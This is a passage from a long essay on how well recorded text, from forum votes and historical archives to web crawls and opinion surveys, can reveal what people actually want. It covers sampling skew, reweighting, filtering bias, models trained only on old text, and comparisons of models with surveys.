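Wang and colleagues suspect that the tests of liking showed no progress partly because tastes differ. Suppose 60% of readers prefer a short answer and the rest prefer a long one. Given enough votes, the formula will put the short answer about 0.4 points ahead, which reflects the group's overall preference but is wrong for the 40% who prefer the long answer. More votes would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. Russell wants a separate model of each person for a similar reason.

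Votes also partly reflect how an answer looks. StackExchange voters tend to favour longer answers, and the models learned this quickly. Early in training, one model predicted the higher-voted answer 82% of the time when it was the longer one but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one, though the second figure rose as training went on.

A forum vote is a judgment of a piece of text by someone who chose to read it, and forum users are not typical of humanity. The voter also rarely has to live with the result. For example, the Anthropic dataset included a Reddit forum for relationship advice, where a stranger can upvote "leave him" without losing a partner.

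### Are norms the better target?

Many recorded judgments express norms, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that machines should learn those norms rather than look for preferences behind them. Preferences vary with context, change over time and depend on one another, so it is hard to see how they could give a machine a coherent target. The paper proposes that an AI system should meet the standards of its role, as we expect doctors and referees to do. A general-purpose assistant would aim to meet the ideal of a good assistant, rather than satisfy any one person's preferences or follow the morality of all humanity.

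On this account, developers already do something similar without describing it that way. When a rater compares two answers to a question about making poison and marks the refusal as better, she is applying a standard of harmlessness, not reporting what she would want if she had asked the question. A reward model trained on her ratings learns that standard. It doesn't recover a "true reward function" from her head, because there was none.

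This seems right about the ratings, and it is a good reason not to count them as direct evidence of what raters want. It is a less convincing reason to give up on preferences, because a role can have bad standards. A commissioner in 1850 met the standards of his role by sending fugitives back, and it is hard to explain what was wrong with those standards without mentioning what the fugitives wanted. Letting everyone affected negotiate the standards would help, but they would bring their preferences to the negotiation.

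The standards for a good assistant also depend on people's preferences. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* defines helpfulness as always trying to do what is in people's best interests. An assistant can't do that for the woman with the peaceful breakfast unless it knows why she is avoiding coffee.

Nay's proposal separates norms from preferences. The machine would learn what to do from the instructions and inferred preferences of the person it serves, and it would learn from public law what it must not do to everyone else. The Fugitive Slave Act would still be a problem, because it forbade people to help those who had escaped slavery and commanded people to do harm.

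## Whose preferences does the historical record leave out?

Most people who have ever lived left no writing, so their preferences survive only where somebody else wrote them down. People with less power were less likely to leave a record. Before the American Civil War, several southern states ignored the wishes of enslaved people and also kept most of them from recording those wishes by making it a crime to teach them to read.

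Russell made his remark about kings, princes and elite white men in answer to a question from Chris Anderson, who runs the TED conference. Anderson had asked what would stop a robot from reading literature, deciding that knowledge is better than ignorance and rewriting its own goals. Russell replied that its designers would make it interpret the evidence correctly, and that it would understand, for example, that books are biased. He acknowledged that the problem was complicated.

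A machine needs to understand the bias in the record, but that won't reveal what the people left out wanted. Knowing that a chronicler ignored peasants, for example, is only a reason not to rely on him as a guide to them. Also, Russell was talking about who appears in books, but who writes them matters at least as much, since a duke's novel about a ploughman contains the duke's idea of what a ploughman wants.

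### How few people wrote

William Harris estimated in *Ancient Literacy* (1989) that more than 90% of people in the Roman Empire could not read or write. About 30% of men and 10% of women in England could sign their names in the early 1640s, according to David Cressy's *Literacy and the Social Order* (1980). Historians count signatures because many oaths and registers survive. Some people who signed with a cross could probably read, since schools taught reading before writing. By a common estimate, about 12% of adults worldwide were literate in 1820, compared with nearly 90% today.

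The record can become less representative even as literacy spreads. In *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction* (2018), Ted Underwood, David Bamman and Sabrina Lee studied about 104,000 works of fiction and found that women wrote roughly half of the titles around 1850 but only about a quarter around 1950. Male authors also gave female characters much less space than female authors did, so there were fewer women in the novels as well.

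Most writing has been lost. *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont et al., 2022) estimated that about two-thirds of medieval romances and heroic tales survive, but only 9% of the manuscripts that contained them. It used a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have failed to spot. These manuscripts were expensive and people looked after them, so love letters and shopping lists have presumably survived at much lower rates. Clay tablets are an exception because a fire that destroys papyrus bakes them hard, which is partly why so many receipts for barley survive.

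Digitisation changes the proportions again. In *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* (2015), Eitan Pechenick, Christopher Danforth and Peter Dodds examined Google's collection of more than 8 million scanned books. They pointed out that it resembles a library with one copy of each book, so a bestseller counts no more than a book that nobody read, and a single prolific author can noticeably raise the frequency of a phrase. Scientific writing also took up a growing share of the collection during the twentieth century. Suppose scientists never use the word "love" and everyone else uses it at a constant rate. If scientific writing grows from 10% to 40% of the text, the frequency of "love" will fall by a third, even though people's feelings have not changed.

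The text that developers collect for language models is just as lopsided. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus of 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7% of it, while the proceedings of the Old Bailey, the London criminal court where maids and pickpockets testified, make up 0.07%.

Poor scans make some texts harder for models to learn from. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) compared models trained on the raw output of text-recognition software with models trained on human transcriptions of the same old texts. With the same amount of computing, the models trained on raw output achieved only 30% of the performance of those trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the output raised this to 70%. The software makes more mistakes on complicated layouts and dirty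 scans, so it will probably transcribe a cheaply printed radical newspaper less accurately than a bound volume of sermons.

### Counting some texts more than others

When a group is known to be underrepresented, a machine can give that group's texts more weight. Pollsters reweight their samples in the same way when too few young people answer the phone.

Suppose elites are 10% of a population but write 95% of the texts, and that 80% of elites and 30% of everyone else want a certain policy. If a machine counts every text equally, it will estimate support at

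0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 30% = 77.5%

If it weights each group by its share of the population instead, it gets

0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 30% = 35%

The correction changes the policy's estimated popularity from very popular to quite unpopular. To make it, the machine has to weight each text by an ordinary person about 171 times as heavily as each text by a member of the elite.

The correction makes the estimate much less precise. Out of 1,000 texts, only 50 come from ordinary people, and those 50 carry 90% of the weight after the correction. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays from the truth by chance, rises from about 1.3 percentage points to about 5.8. The thousand texts then give about as much information as a random survey of 67 people. A machine that skipped the correction would report the smaller standard error even though its estimate was badly wrong.

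If ordinary people left no texts, reweighting can't help. Support could be anywhere from 8%, if none of them wanted the policy, to 98%, if all of them did. Reading more texts by the elite wouldn't narrow that range.

Reweighting also assumes that the people who wrote were typical of their group. Perhaps the 50 ordinary authors learned to write from a clergyman and picked up some of his opinions. If 45% of such authors want the policy, compared with 30% of all ordinary people, the reweighted estimate will be 48.5% when the true figure is 35%. Collecting more texts from similar authors would reduce the standard error but not this bias. Reweighting also requires knowing who wrote each text, which is often difficult. Many authors were anonymous, and Mary Ann Evans published her novels as George Eliot.

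A machine should treat the preferences of people who left no record as unknown. This suits Russell's design quite well, because a machine that is uncertain what someone wants has a reason to ask or watch them. It can do that only with the living, but they are also the only people who need its help. The danger is that it will fail to account for its uncertainty and confidently apply what it learned about dukes to a ploughman's descendants.

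### People who left no writing of their own

Historians have learned much about people who couldn't write, mostly from documents that other people produced for other purposes. Court records are among the richest. In the 1570s, inquisitors in Friuli, in north-eastern Italy, began to question peasants who said that their spirits went out at night, armed with fennel stalks, to fight witches and save the harvest. The inquisitors had expected to hear about devil worship. In *The Night Battles* (1966), Carlo Ginzburg argued that this mismatch makes the testimony more credible, because the inquisitors were unlikely to have suggested such a story. Over decades of questioning, the peasants' accounts came to resemble the witches' sabbath that the inquisitors had in mind.

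A statement that baffled the inquisitor is stronger evidence of what the peasant believed than one he expected, because leading questions or threats are less likely to have produced it. Suppose an expected statement had a 90% chance of appearing in the notary's notes if she believed it and a 60% chance if she didn't, while the chances for a baffling statement were 40% and 2%. If each belief was as likely as not beforehand, then by Bayes' rule the expected statement raises its probability to 0.60, and the baffling one raises it to 0.95.

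People also change their testimony depending on who is recording it. In the 1930s, the Federal Writers' Project, a government programme that employed writers, interviewed more than 2,000 Americans who had been enslaved. Two of its interviewers separately visited Susan Hamlin in Charleston. She told Jessie Butler, a white woman whom she seems to have mistaken for a welfare official, that her owner had been a good man. She told Augustus Ladson, who was Black, about brutal whippings and about people screaming as their relatives were sold away. James Davidson and Mark Lytle compared the two interviews in *After the Fact* (1982). Most of the project's interviewers were white, so a machine that treated their notes as accurate would underestimate how much enslaved people had hated slavery.

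Petitioners, like the villages that wanted grain, had reasons to choose their words carefully. English paupers who lived away from their home parish often wrote to it for money, or had a neighbour write for them. Many warned that they would otherwise have to come home, where supporting them would cost the parish more. Their letters are doubtful evidence of how ill or desperate they were, but the threat makes sense only if both the paupers and the parish preferred that they stay where they were.

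*History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, describes research by Cummins and Noble, who used language models to extract religious language and economic information from British wills written between 1300 and 1850. They wanted to distinguish sincere from nominal religiosity. A scribe might add a pious opening out of habit, but leaving money to a church meant leaving less to the children. However, people with nothing to leave rarely made wills, and until 1882 most married women in England needed their husband's consent to make one. The paper also mentions work by Ash and Xue, who measured values such as work ethic and individualism from proverbs. People who can't write can still repeat proverbs, but these enter the written record only if someone collects them.

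Account books can show the choices of people who had very few. John Hook, a storekeeper in eighteenth-century Virginia, recorded the purchases of enslaved customers. In *Buying into the World of Goods* (2008), Ann Smart Martin describes one of these customers, Suckey, who traded cotton for a looking glass. Her owner had no need for her to own a mirror, so she probably wanted it herself.

Even a hostile writer can be informative when a mistake would hurt his own interests. Slaveholders who advertised for fugitives in newspapers wanted readers to find them, so they described the fugitives carefully and guessed where they were heading, often naming the place where a man's wife lived. They had no sympathy with his wish to be with her, and mentioned it only because it might help someone catch him.

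A machine needs information about who wrote such documents and why, but preparing text for a model can remove it. When Luo and colleagues cleaned the Old Bailey proceedings to keep modern material out of their corpus, they deleted the lines crediting shorthand writers and editors. This was reasonable for their purposes, but a machine would need those lines to estimate how much a particular shorthand writer tended to change a maid's testimony.

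### Do the preferences of the dead tell us about the living?

Even a perfect record of what everyone wanted in 1850 would be an uneven guide to what people want now, because some preferences change much more than others. People in every century have complained about hunger and toothache, so old records are enough to show that people still dislike both, but opinions about who should marry whom have changed a great deal.

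Suppose the majority view on some yes-or-no question has a 1% chance of reversing every 25 years. The majority view in 1850 would have a 93% chance of matching the one in 2025. If the chance of a reversal is 10%, this falls to about 60%, which is not much better than tossing a coin. A machine could compare texts from different periods to estimate how quickly different kinds of preference change, and discount old evidence more for those that change faster.

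An outdated preference can still be useful if the machine learns the reasons for it. A farmer's wife in 1850 might have wanted eight children because she expected some to die and hoped the others would support her in old age. With vaccines and a pension, she might have wanted two. A machine that learned only the number would be wrong about how many children her great-great-granddaughter wants. If it also learned that the farmer's wife feared losing children and being destitute, it would have learned something true of both women.

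The meanings of words also change. Göttlich and colleagues mention research by Chen, Duffy and Weigand, who traced how British scientific writers used "race" in different senses during the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. A machine that treated the word as having one fixed meaning would misread what those writers thought, quite apart from whether anyone still agrees with them.

### Learning from the direction of change

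Old texts also show moral views changing. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry that AI systems trained on current opinions will reinforce those opinions in their users, including moral mistakes nobody has noticed yet. If people in 1750 had used assistants trained on the opinions of their time, for example, slavery might have taken longer to abolish. Qiu and colleagues therefore want machines to learn how moral views develop.

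"ProgressGym: Alignment with a Millennium of Moral Progress" uses 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022. For each of nine centuries, it further trains two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model on that century's text, producing 18 models to stand in for people of the past. It scores the models' values on 19 dimensions with about 5,100 questions. It then tests AI systems on keeping up with the stand-ins' changing values, predicting future values, and interacting with stand-ins whose values the system can influence.

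It is unclear whether forecasting helped. On the prediction task, with one common kind of post-training, the best forecasting method scored 29.5, compared with 23.3 for keeping up with current values. With another kind, keeping up scored higher, 31.7 to 30.1. The simpler of the two forecasting methods did not score highest on any task. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as exploratory.

Qiu and colleagues also report that the models standing in for people of the past had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values, and that the texts lacked cultural diversity. Nearly all of the text is in English, and the published document counts and average lengths imply that about two-thirds of it is legal. Each model also started as a modern one, so even the model meant to represent the seventeenth century had already been trained on text about the abolition of slavery.

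Changes in the sources can easily look like changes in values. Qiu and colleagues found that the religious content of their texts peaked in the sixteenth century and fell sharply after the seventeenth, which they link to the Reformation and the Enlightenment. But one of their largest sources, Early English Books Online, stops at 1700. Part of the fall may therefore come from a change in the mix of texts, just as "love" makes up a smaller share of the words in a library as it adds chemistry books.

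A more basic difficulty is that a change in values can be predictable without being an improvement. The benchmark rewards a system more for matching the values of later centuries, although Qiu and colleagues say they make no prior assumption about the direction of moral progress. Europeans greatly expanded the Atlantic slave trade during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, so an accurate forecaster in 1600 would have predicted growing acceptance of it. Someone has to judge which changes were improvements, because that can't be determined from their dates alone.

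### Models that have read only old text

*Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* points out that today's commercial models are trained on Sanskrit commentaries, medieval Persian poetry and Victorian advertisements as well as Reddit posts. Their training data also covers events after the older texts were written, and instructing the models to ignore those events doesn't work reliably. Researchers have therefore started to train models from scratch on old text alone.

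Göttlich and colleagues built one such family, Ranke-4B (2025). According to Luo and colleagues, the models were trained on 80 billion tokens, with cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946. Göttlich and colleagues report that these models reproduce the beliefs and moral judgments of a period more reliably than prompting-based approaches do. Luo and colleagues trained their own model, TypewriterLM, with a cut-off of 1913. Levine and colleagues' Talkie is larger, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931.

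A cut-off sets only the latest date of the text. Most of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from the nineteenth century, so the model's opinions shouldn't be treated as those of 1913. Later material also gets in by accident, through misdated documents or modern footnotes. Talkie, for example, picked up information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Its developers also used a current Claude model to judge its answers during post-training, and Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this inevitably made its behaviour less true to the period.

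These models do generate text expressing attitudes that most people now reject. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had Talkie complete sentences based on old opinion polls. Its completions described interracial marriages as unsuccessful because racial differences disturbed their harmony. They also supported spanking misbehaving children and the death penalty for murder.

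The problem also appears in other languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase about the "Jewish question" in Galicia, then under Austrian rule, one model produced a newspaper column about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and another produced a column of invented population figures. Given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the second model produced a birth notice. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) introduces a Classical Chinese language model that likewise reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy.

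Such output is evidence about the people who wrote the columns, and perhaps about their readers, but it reveals almost nothing about what a Jewish tavern-keeper wanted. Most Jews in Galicia spoke Yiddish, so even those who wrote a great deal might not appear in a Polish corpus. Similarly, Classical Chinese took years of study, and few farmers or women had the chance to learn it.

Fiction from recent decades shows attitudes changing more gradually. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules”* (2025) reports on models trained further on 593 novels, grouped by decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. The share of responses that portrayed women in leadership roles rose from 8% to 22%, with a jump from 4% to 12% in the 1990s. The figures show what novelists of each decade found natural to write, which may have been ahead of or behind what their readers wanted.

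A single answer from a model can also hide disagreement within a period. Yakura and colleagues sampled each of Talkie's answers repeatedly and generally kept the most common position. One of their sentences came from a 1936 poll question about whether a married woman should take a job if her husband could support her. In polls from the late 1930s, most Americans disapproved but about a fifth approved, and a model's answer that gives only the majority view leaves out that fifth.

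People who talk to these models may forget such limits. In the main experiment, 240 people in the United States and Britain talked to either Talkie or a current model and tried to predict its moral judgments. Beforehand, they tended to think that people valued kindness and honesty more a century ago than today. Those who talked to Talkie lowered their average rating of people a century ago from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while the others lowered theirs only from 5.54 to 5.39. Yet Yakura and colleagues warn that Talkie does not represent what "people in 1930" believed, because literate and well-connected people produced most of the surviving text. Participants revised their opinion of a whole population after talking to a model of its published writing. They also tended to ask about race and women's rights, topics on which they expected the past to look bad.

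*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could distinguish between people who lived at the same time. Its 866 questions are based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930 and specify who is supposed to be answering. One question asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India. A British government commission gave Macaulay the credit in 1882, but the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu wrote in 1922 that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his minute on the subject. A model that offered a single "period view" would have to leave out one of these accounts.

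Talkie was better than the other models at judging which answers were likely to be authentic, but current commercial models were much better at writing answers. For the writing tasks, the researchers set the average score for genuine passages at 90. GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and the conversational version of Talkie scored 32.9. When the researchers gave the slightly older GPT-5.4 the wrong description of the speaker, its score fell from 68 to 54, so it was clearly using the description. Even the best models tended to caricature the past, for instance by making female characters too pious.

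Underwood and colleagues sought out books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and books published in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo. They still say that a benchmark based on published writing mainly reflects elite experience. Testing whether a model could represent people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would require a very different benchmark, and most of those people left nothing to compare the model's answers with.

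## Does the present-day internet represent humanity?

The internet includes writing from many more kinds of people than any earlier record, but the part used to train language models leans heavily towards people who are rich, educated, fluent in English and inclined to post online. Developers take most of their pretraining text from the web, largely through Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies public web pages and shares them for free. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) audited 12 openly available training corpora in *Data Caricatures* and found that Common Crawl supplied at least 78% of the documents in all but two.

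### From a wish to a training document

Suppose Meena, a farmer in rural Gujarat, India, wants the bus to stop at the clinic. A model can't learn this from her own words until she gets online. According to the United Nations agency for digital technologies (ITU, 2026), 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion do not. The share online is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. It is also higher in cities (82%) than in the countryside (63%), and higher among men (79%) than among women (74%).

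If a passenger complains about the bus in a private message to her sister, no web crawler will see it, and people probably express most of their everyday wants in messages like that. Running a website is even rarer than posting in public, and a bus company is much more likely to have one than its passengers are. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) studied 10.3 million English-language websites that had a page describing their creators. About three-quarters belonged to organisations. The individuals who gave an occupation most often worked in the arts, design, entertainment, sport or media.

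A crawler finds new pages mainly by following links from pages it already knows, so it can miss a village noticeboard that nobody links to. Estimates of how much of the web is in each language differ widely. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites whose language is known. OBDILCI, a research group that counts pages and allows for sites in several languages, puts English at about 20%, Chinese at 19% and Hindi at 4%. Common Crawl's collection is closer to the W3Techs estimate, and Common Crawl acknowledges that the collection overrepresents English.

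An automatically generated table in Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* puts Gujarati at 0.0127% of Common Crawl's pages, although about 65 million people, or 0.8% of humanity, speak it as their first language. If those figures are right, Gujarati has about a sixtieth of the pages that its number of speakers would suggest. Meena could write in English instead, but her post might still be discarded. Lucy and colleagues found that the software that developers use to pick out English pages can discard English from countries where people mostly speak another language, because it treats each page as being in a single language.

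Developers also remove duplicates. If Meena and 400 neighbours all post the same petition, a deduplication program may keep one copy, leaving one document to represent 401 people. The program also helps by deleting spam, but it doesn't filter out one person who makes the same complaint in 400 different ways.

The remaining step is a quality filter. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places it after language identification and deduplication, though the order varies. Losses at these steps multiply. If one group's wishes are half as likely as everyone else's to survive each of five steps, they are one thirty-second as likely to survive all five.

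### Whose writing counts as high quality?

Much of the web is advertising, computer code and boilerplate, so developers need a way to choose which text to train on. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI trained a simple classifier to tell books, Wikipedia and pages linked from popular Reddit posts apart from random web pages, then kept more of the web text that resembled the first group. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, which they could match to census data about each school's neighbourhood.

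Newspapers from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban places scored higher. Each effect was modest. A doubling of local house prices raised the average score by about 1 percentage point, as did an increase of 17 points in the share of adults with degrees. The published coefficients imply a combined gap of about 13 points between a school of 2,000 students in a county that is 10% rural, where homes cost $800,000 and 65% of adults have degrees, and a school of 250 in a county that is 90% rural, where homes cost $100,000 and 15% have degrees. But the measured characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

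The filter's effect on particular kinds of writing may matter more for learning preferences. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Pieces containing "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower than similar pieces without them, although sentences like "I wish the canteen served breakfast" are some of the most direct evidence of preferences. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, so the filter did not select for accuracy either.

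The texts that OpenAI used as models of quality were written by a narrow group of people. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2016 survey, now old, in which 71% of Reddit users were men and 59% were aged 18 to 29. Women have always been underrepresented among Wikipedia's editors, and Wikimedia Foundation surveys have generally found that they make up less than a fifth.

More recent audits cover many more filters. Deas and colleagues tested 16 on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and 13 were more likely to remove it than the English associated with white Americans. African American Language made up between 0.0009% and 0.18% of the documents in the corpora they examined, and those documents often represented it poorly. In one corpus, about 12% of the documents that a classifier had labelled as African American Language overlapped substantially with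 hip hop lyrics. Native speakers thought that 51% of the texts in which they recognised features of their language were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were social media posts in which companies imitated the style to sell things.

In at least one case, filtering depended more on a page's subject than on where it came from. Lucy and colleagues found that a popular set of filtering rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe, compared with 47% of pages about women's fashion and 19% of pages about law. Many of the fashion pages were product lists with little useful information, so part of that loss is justified.

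Filters meant to remove offensive text cause a different kind of loss. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, studied web sentences that at least one of four such filters had flagged. A widely used list of sexual words accounted for 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 49% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. A list of racial and misogynist slurs showed the opposite pattern, because it contains no slurs against transgender people. Two students who read 500 of the sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The sample was weighted towards cases where the filters disagreed, so this figure probably overstates how often they are wrong. One flagged sentence, about how audiences in the early 1970s received a Black woman who sang about sex, records what people disapproved of, as the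 builder's complaint about bribes does.

### A few people write most of it

Even among internet users, a small minority writes most of what everyone else reads. Pew Research Center's *A small group of prolific users* (2019) reported that a small group wrote most political tweets by American adults, only 22% of whom used Twitter at the time. In *Inside the Funhouse Mirror Factory* (2024), the psychologists Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel report that the most active 10% of users write about 97% of political posts. They also cite research in which 3% of active accounts were toxic but produced 33% of the content, so the average toxic account produced about 16 times as much as the average non-toxic one.

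Suppose a town builds a cycle lane. 10% of residents hate it, the other 90% mildly like it, and those who hate it write 97% of the posts on the town's forum. Counting posts would put opposition at 97% instead of 10%. Counting authors would help, but training corpora rarely record who wrote what, and most of the residents who like the lane never post.

The number of posts a person writes about something is some evidence of how much they care about it. Somebody who writes fifty posts about a cycle lane probably cares about it more than somebody who writes none, but they may also have more free time or enjoy arguing. A machine that measured strength of feeling by volume would overestimate how strongly people with free time or a liking for argument feel, compared with everyone else.

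Silence also encourages more silence. Robertson and colleagues argue that people who read extreme posts come to think extreme views are normal. A resident who likes the cycle lane may decide she is the only one and keep quiet, much like the citizens in Kuran's examples, though here nobody is threatening her. *The Tip of the Iceberg*, a preprint by Lisa Oswald and colleagues, warns that researchers make the same mistake as ordinary readers when they infer what the silent majority thinks from what the active minority writes. A language model trained on the forum is no better a guide to the silent majority's views than these readers and researchers are.

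### Comparing models with opinion surveys

Surveys sample the whole population, including people who never post online, so researchers can use them to measure how much of the skew in the text reaches the models. An early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues, 2023), put about 1,500 questions from Pew surveys to nine models and compared their answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Post-trained models' answers shifted towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy respondents. One model approved of President Biden more than 99% of the time, a higher rate than in any large group of people.

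Two other 2023 studies included people outside the United States. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus and colleagues found that a model's answers were most like those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking in another language did not reliably make the answers more like those of that language's speakers. In *Which Humans?*, Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared GPT's answers to World Values Survey questions with those of people in 65 nations. The more a nation differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's (a correlation of −0.70).

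*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of pretraining from those of post-training by testing three open models before and after post-training, on 59 economics questions from a Pew survey. One method had the model repeatedly play a respondent in an interview and tallied its answers. The other asked the model directly what share of people would choose each option. The table shows the average percentage of answers that would have to change to match the real survey, so lower is better. Giving every option an equal share would score 27.1%.

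| Model | Playing respondents: base | Playing respondents: post-trained | Estimating shares: base | Estimating shares: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 26.3% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.8% | 37.2% | 27.8% | 28.5% |
| Olmo-3-32B | 27.4% | 42.7% | 22.3% | 18.5% |

Post-training made all three models much worse at playing respondents, but made two of them somewhat better at estimating. When playing respondents, the base models look unimpressive beside the 27.1%, but their wrong answers were usually next to the right one, such as "somewhat" for "very". They were also fairly accurate about which groups disagree, although they shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size. The post-trained models roughly doubled the differences, turning Republicans and Democrats into caricatures.

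So pretrained models already contain a good deal of information about who thinks what. Post-training makes some of it easier to elicit, but it also makes a model's answers less varied, closer to those of a single person. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which used the World Values Survey, likewise concludes that post-training erases differences between cultures. Grief-Albert and colleagues could not check whether the pattern holds for the strongest models, because companies don't release the base versions.

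Those stronger models are better at estimating, though they are still no substitute for asking people. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measured 16 models in an unusually intuitive unit. A model is worth r respondents if its estimates are as accurate, on average, as a survey of r people picked at random:

r = V / G

Here G is the model's average squared error and V is the average squared error of a survey of one person. On 961 questions from established surveys, the models were as accurate as surveys of between 6 and 23 people, and Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate. If a population splits 60 to 40 on a question, a survey of 23 people would typically be off by about 10 percentage points.

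Some of those surveys may have been in the models' training data, so Bang and colleagues added 250 questions from polls taken in October and November 2026, after every model was trained. The best model was then worth 49 respondents. That improvement is mainly due to where the polls came from, since most were from the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better. On surveys of Africa and Latin America and a collection of questions from around the world, the best model was worth only 13 to 17. Accuracy can also vary within a country. Using Chinese survey data, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?* that DeepSeek-V3 failed to capture what people with low incomes or no college education thought about capitalism.

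Consulting more models hardly helps. Together, the 16 models were worth 25 respondents, but would have been worth 207 if their errors had been unrelated. When the best model missed by more than 5 points, the second-best model missed in the same direction 93% of the time. Bang and colleagues suggest that the models lack the same information because they draw on largely the same public record. Agreement between models from rival companies is therefore weak evidence that either is right about people.

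### Text written by machines

Machines now write some of the record. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite ran a detection program on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl. The program classified about half of new articles as mainly machine-written by November 2024, and the share stayed roughly level until the data ended in May 2025. Ahrefs, which sells tools for search marketing, examined 900,000 new web pages in April 2025. It detected some machine-written text in 74% of them but classified only 2.5% as purely machine-written. Detectors make mistakes, and Graphite's flagged about 4% of articles from before ChatGPT existed as machine-written. Both firms' estimates also describe new pages, which are a small part of the web.

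Machines were generating web text long before chatbots. Deas and colleagues' annotators thought that many of the texts with features of African American Language in a corpus collected in 2019 had no human author. Brian Thompson and colleagues found in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) that machine translation makes up a large fraction of all web text in less widely used languages. A page in such a language may therefore express what an advertiser in another country wanted to say.

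A model's output is weak evidence about people because it mostly repeats evidence the reader already has. If a chatbot has learned from a million posts that people like dogs, an essay it writes in praise of dogs adds no new evidence that people like them.

Chatbot text is also less varied than the human writing it imitates. Suppose 60% of people prefer the seaside to the mountains, and a chatbot recommends the seaside 90% of the time because that is the more common view. If half of all travel writing comes from the chatbot, the apparent preference for the seaside rises to 75%, and the next chatbot learns from that writing. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models, rare material disappears first. Later research found that keeping the original human text in the training data largely prevents this, but unusual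 preferences were already rare in that text.

A machine-written page can still express what a person wants. If Meena asks a chatbot to write to the bus company for her and request a stop at the clinic, the letter is good evidence that she wants the stop, though the chatbot chose the courteous tone. By contrast, a site that generates a thousand holiday guides overnight shows mainly that its owner wants advertising revenue.

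### Can the record be repaired?

The most obvious remedy is to collect pages in more languages, and Common Crawl has begun to do this. Vaughan (2025), an engineer there, reported that 67 volunteers had contributed over 4,700 addresses of pages in languages other than English, which the crawler can use to find more. This is worthwhile, but small next to a crawl of billions of pages. The crawler also can't find what nobody has posted, and in some languages it will collect a lot of translated advertising.

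Digitised library collections add carefully edited text that no chatbot wrote. In 2025, Harvard's library released nearly a million scanned volumes in more than 250 languages. Most are old enough to be out of copyright, however, so they have the skew of nineteenth-century publishing rather than that of today's internet. They also contain little evidence of what people think about modern technology such as video calls.

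Developers could also pay people whom the internet underrepresents to write or to be recorded talking. Meena could take part without owning a computer or being able to read. Deas and colleagues found some support for using speech, since most of the filters they tested were more likely to keep transcripts of African American conversations than song lyrics or tweets, but few such transcripts exist online. People also adapt what they say to whoever is paying and listening, as Susan Hamlin did in Charleston. Commissioning enough writing for pretraining would be expensive, so commissioned writing seems better suited to correcting a model than to training one from scratch.

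Surveys are the best check on the result, because the researcher decides who gets asked. They can also improve estimates. In Bang and colleagues' tests on weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as a sample of 31 respondents. This rose to 38.5 respondents once the model had seen the real results of three other questions from the same poll, and to about 50 once it had seen half the poll. Adding twelve other models' predictions to its original estimates raised the figure only from 31 to 33. Knowing the overall result of a question helped even more with particular groups, such as young people or conservatives, improving the model's estimates from the accuracy of a sample of 27 group members to that of 163.

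Surveys reveal opinions only on questions that somebody thought to ask. A questionnaire about trust in government, for example, would not show that residents are bothered by a missing bus stop. Ordinary writing is therefore better for finding out what people care about, although surveys are better for measuring how many people share a concern.

### Is a skewed starting point good enough?

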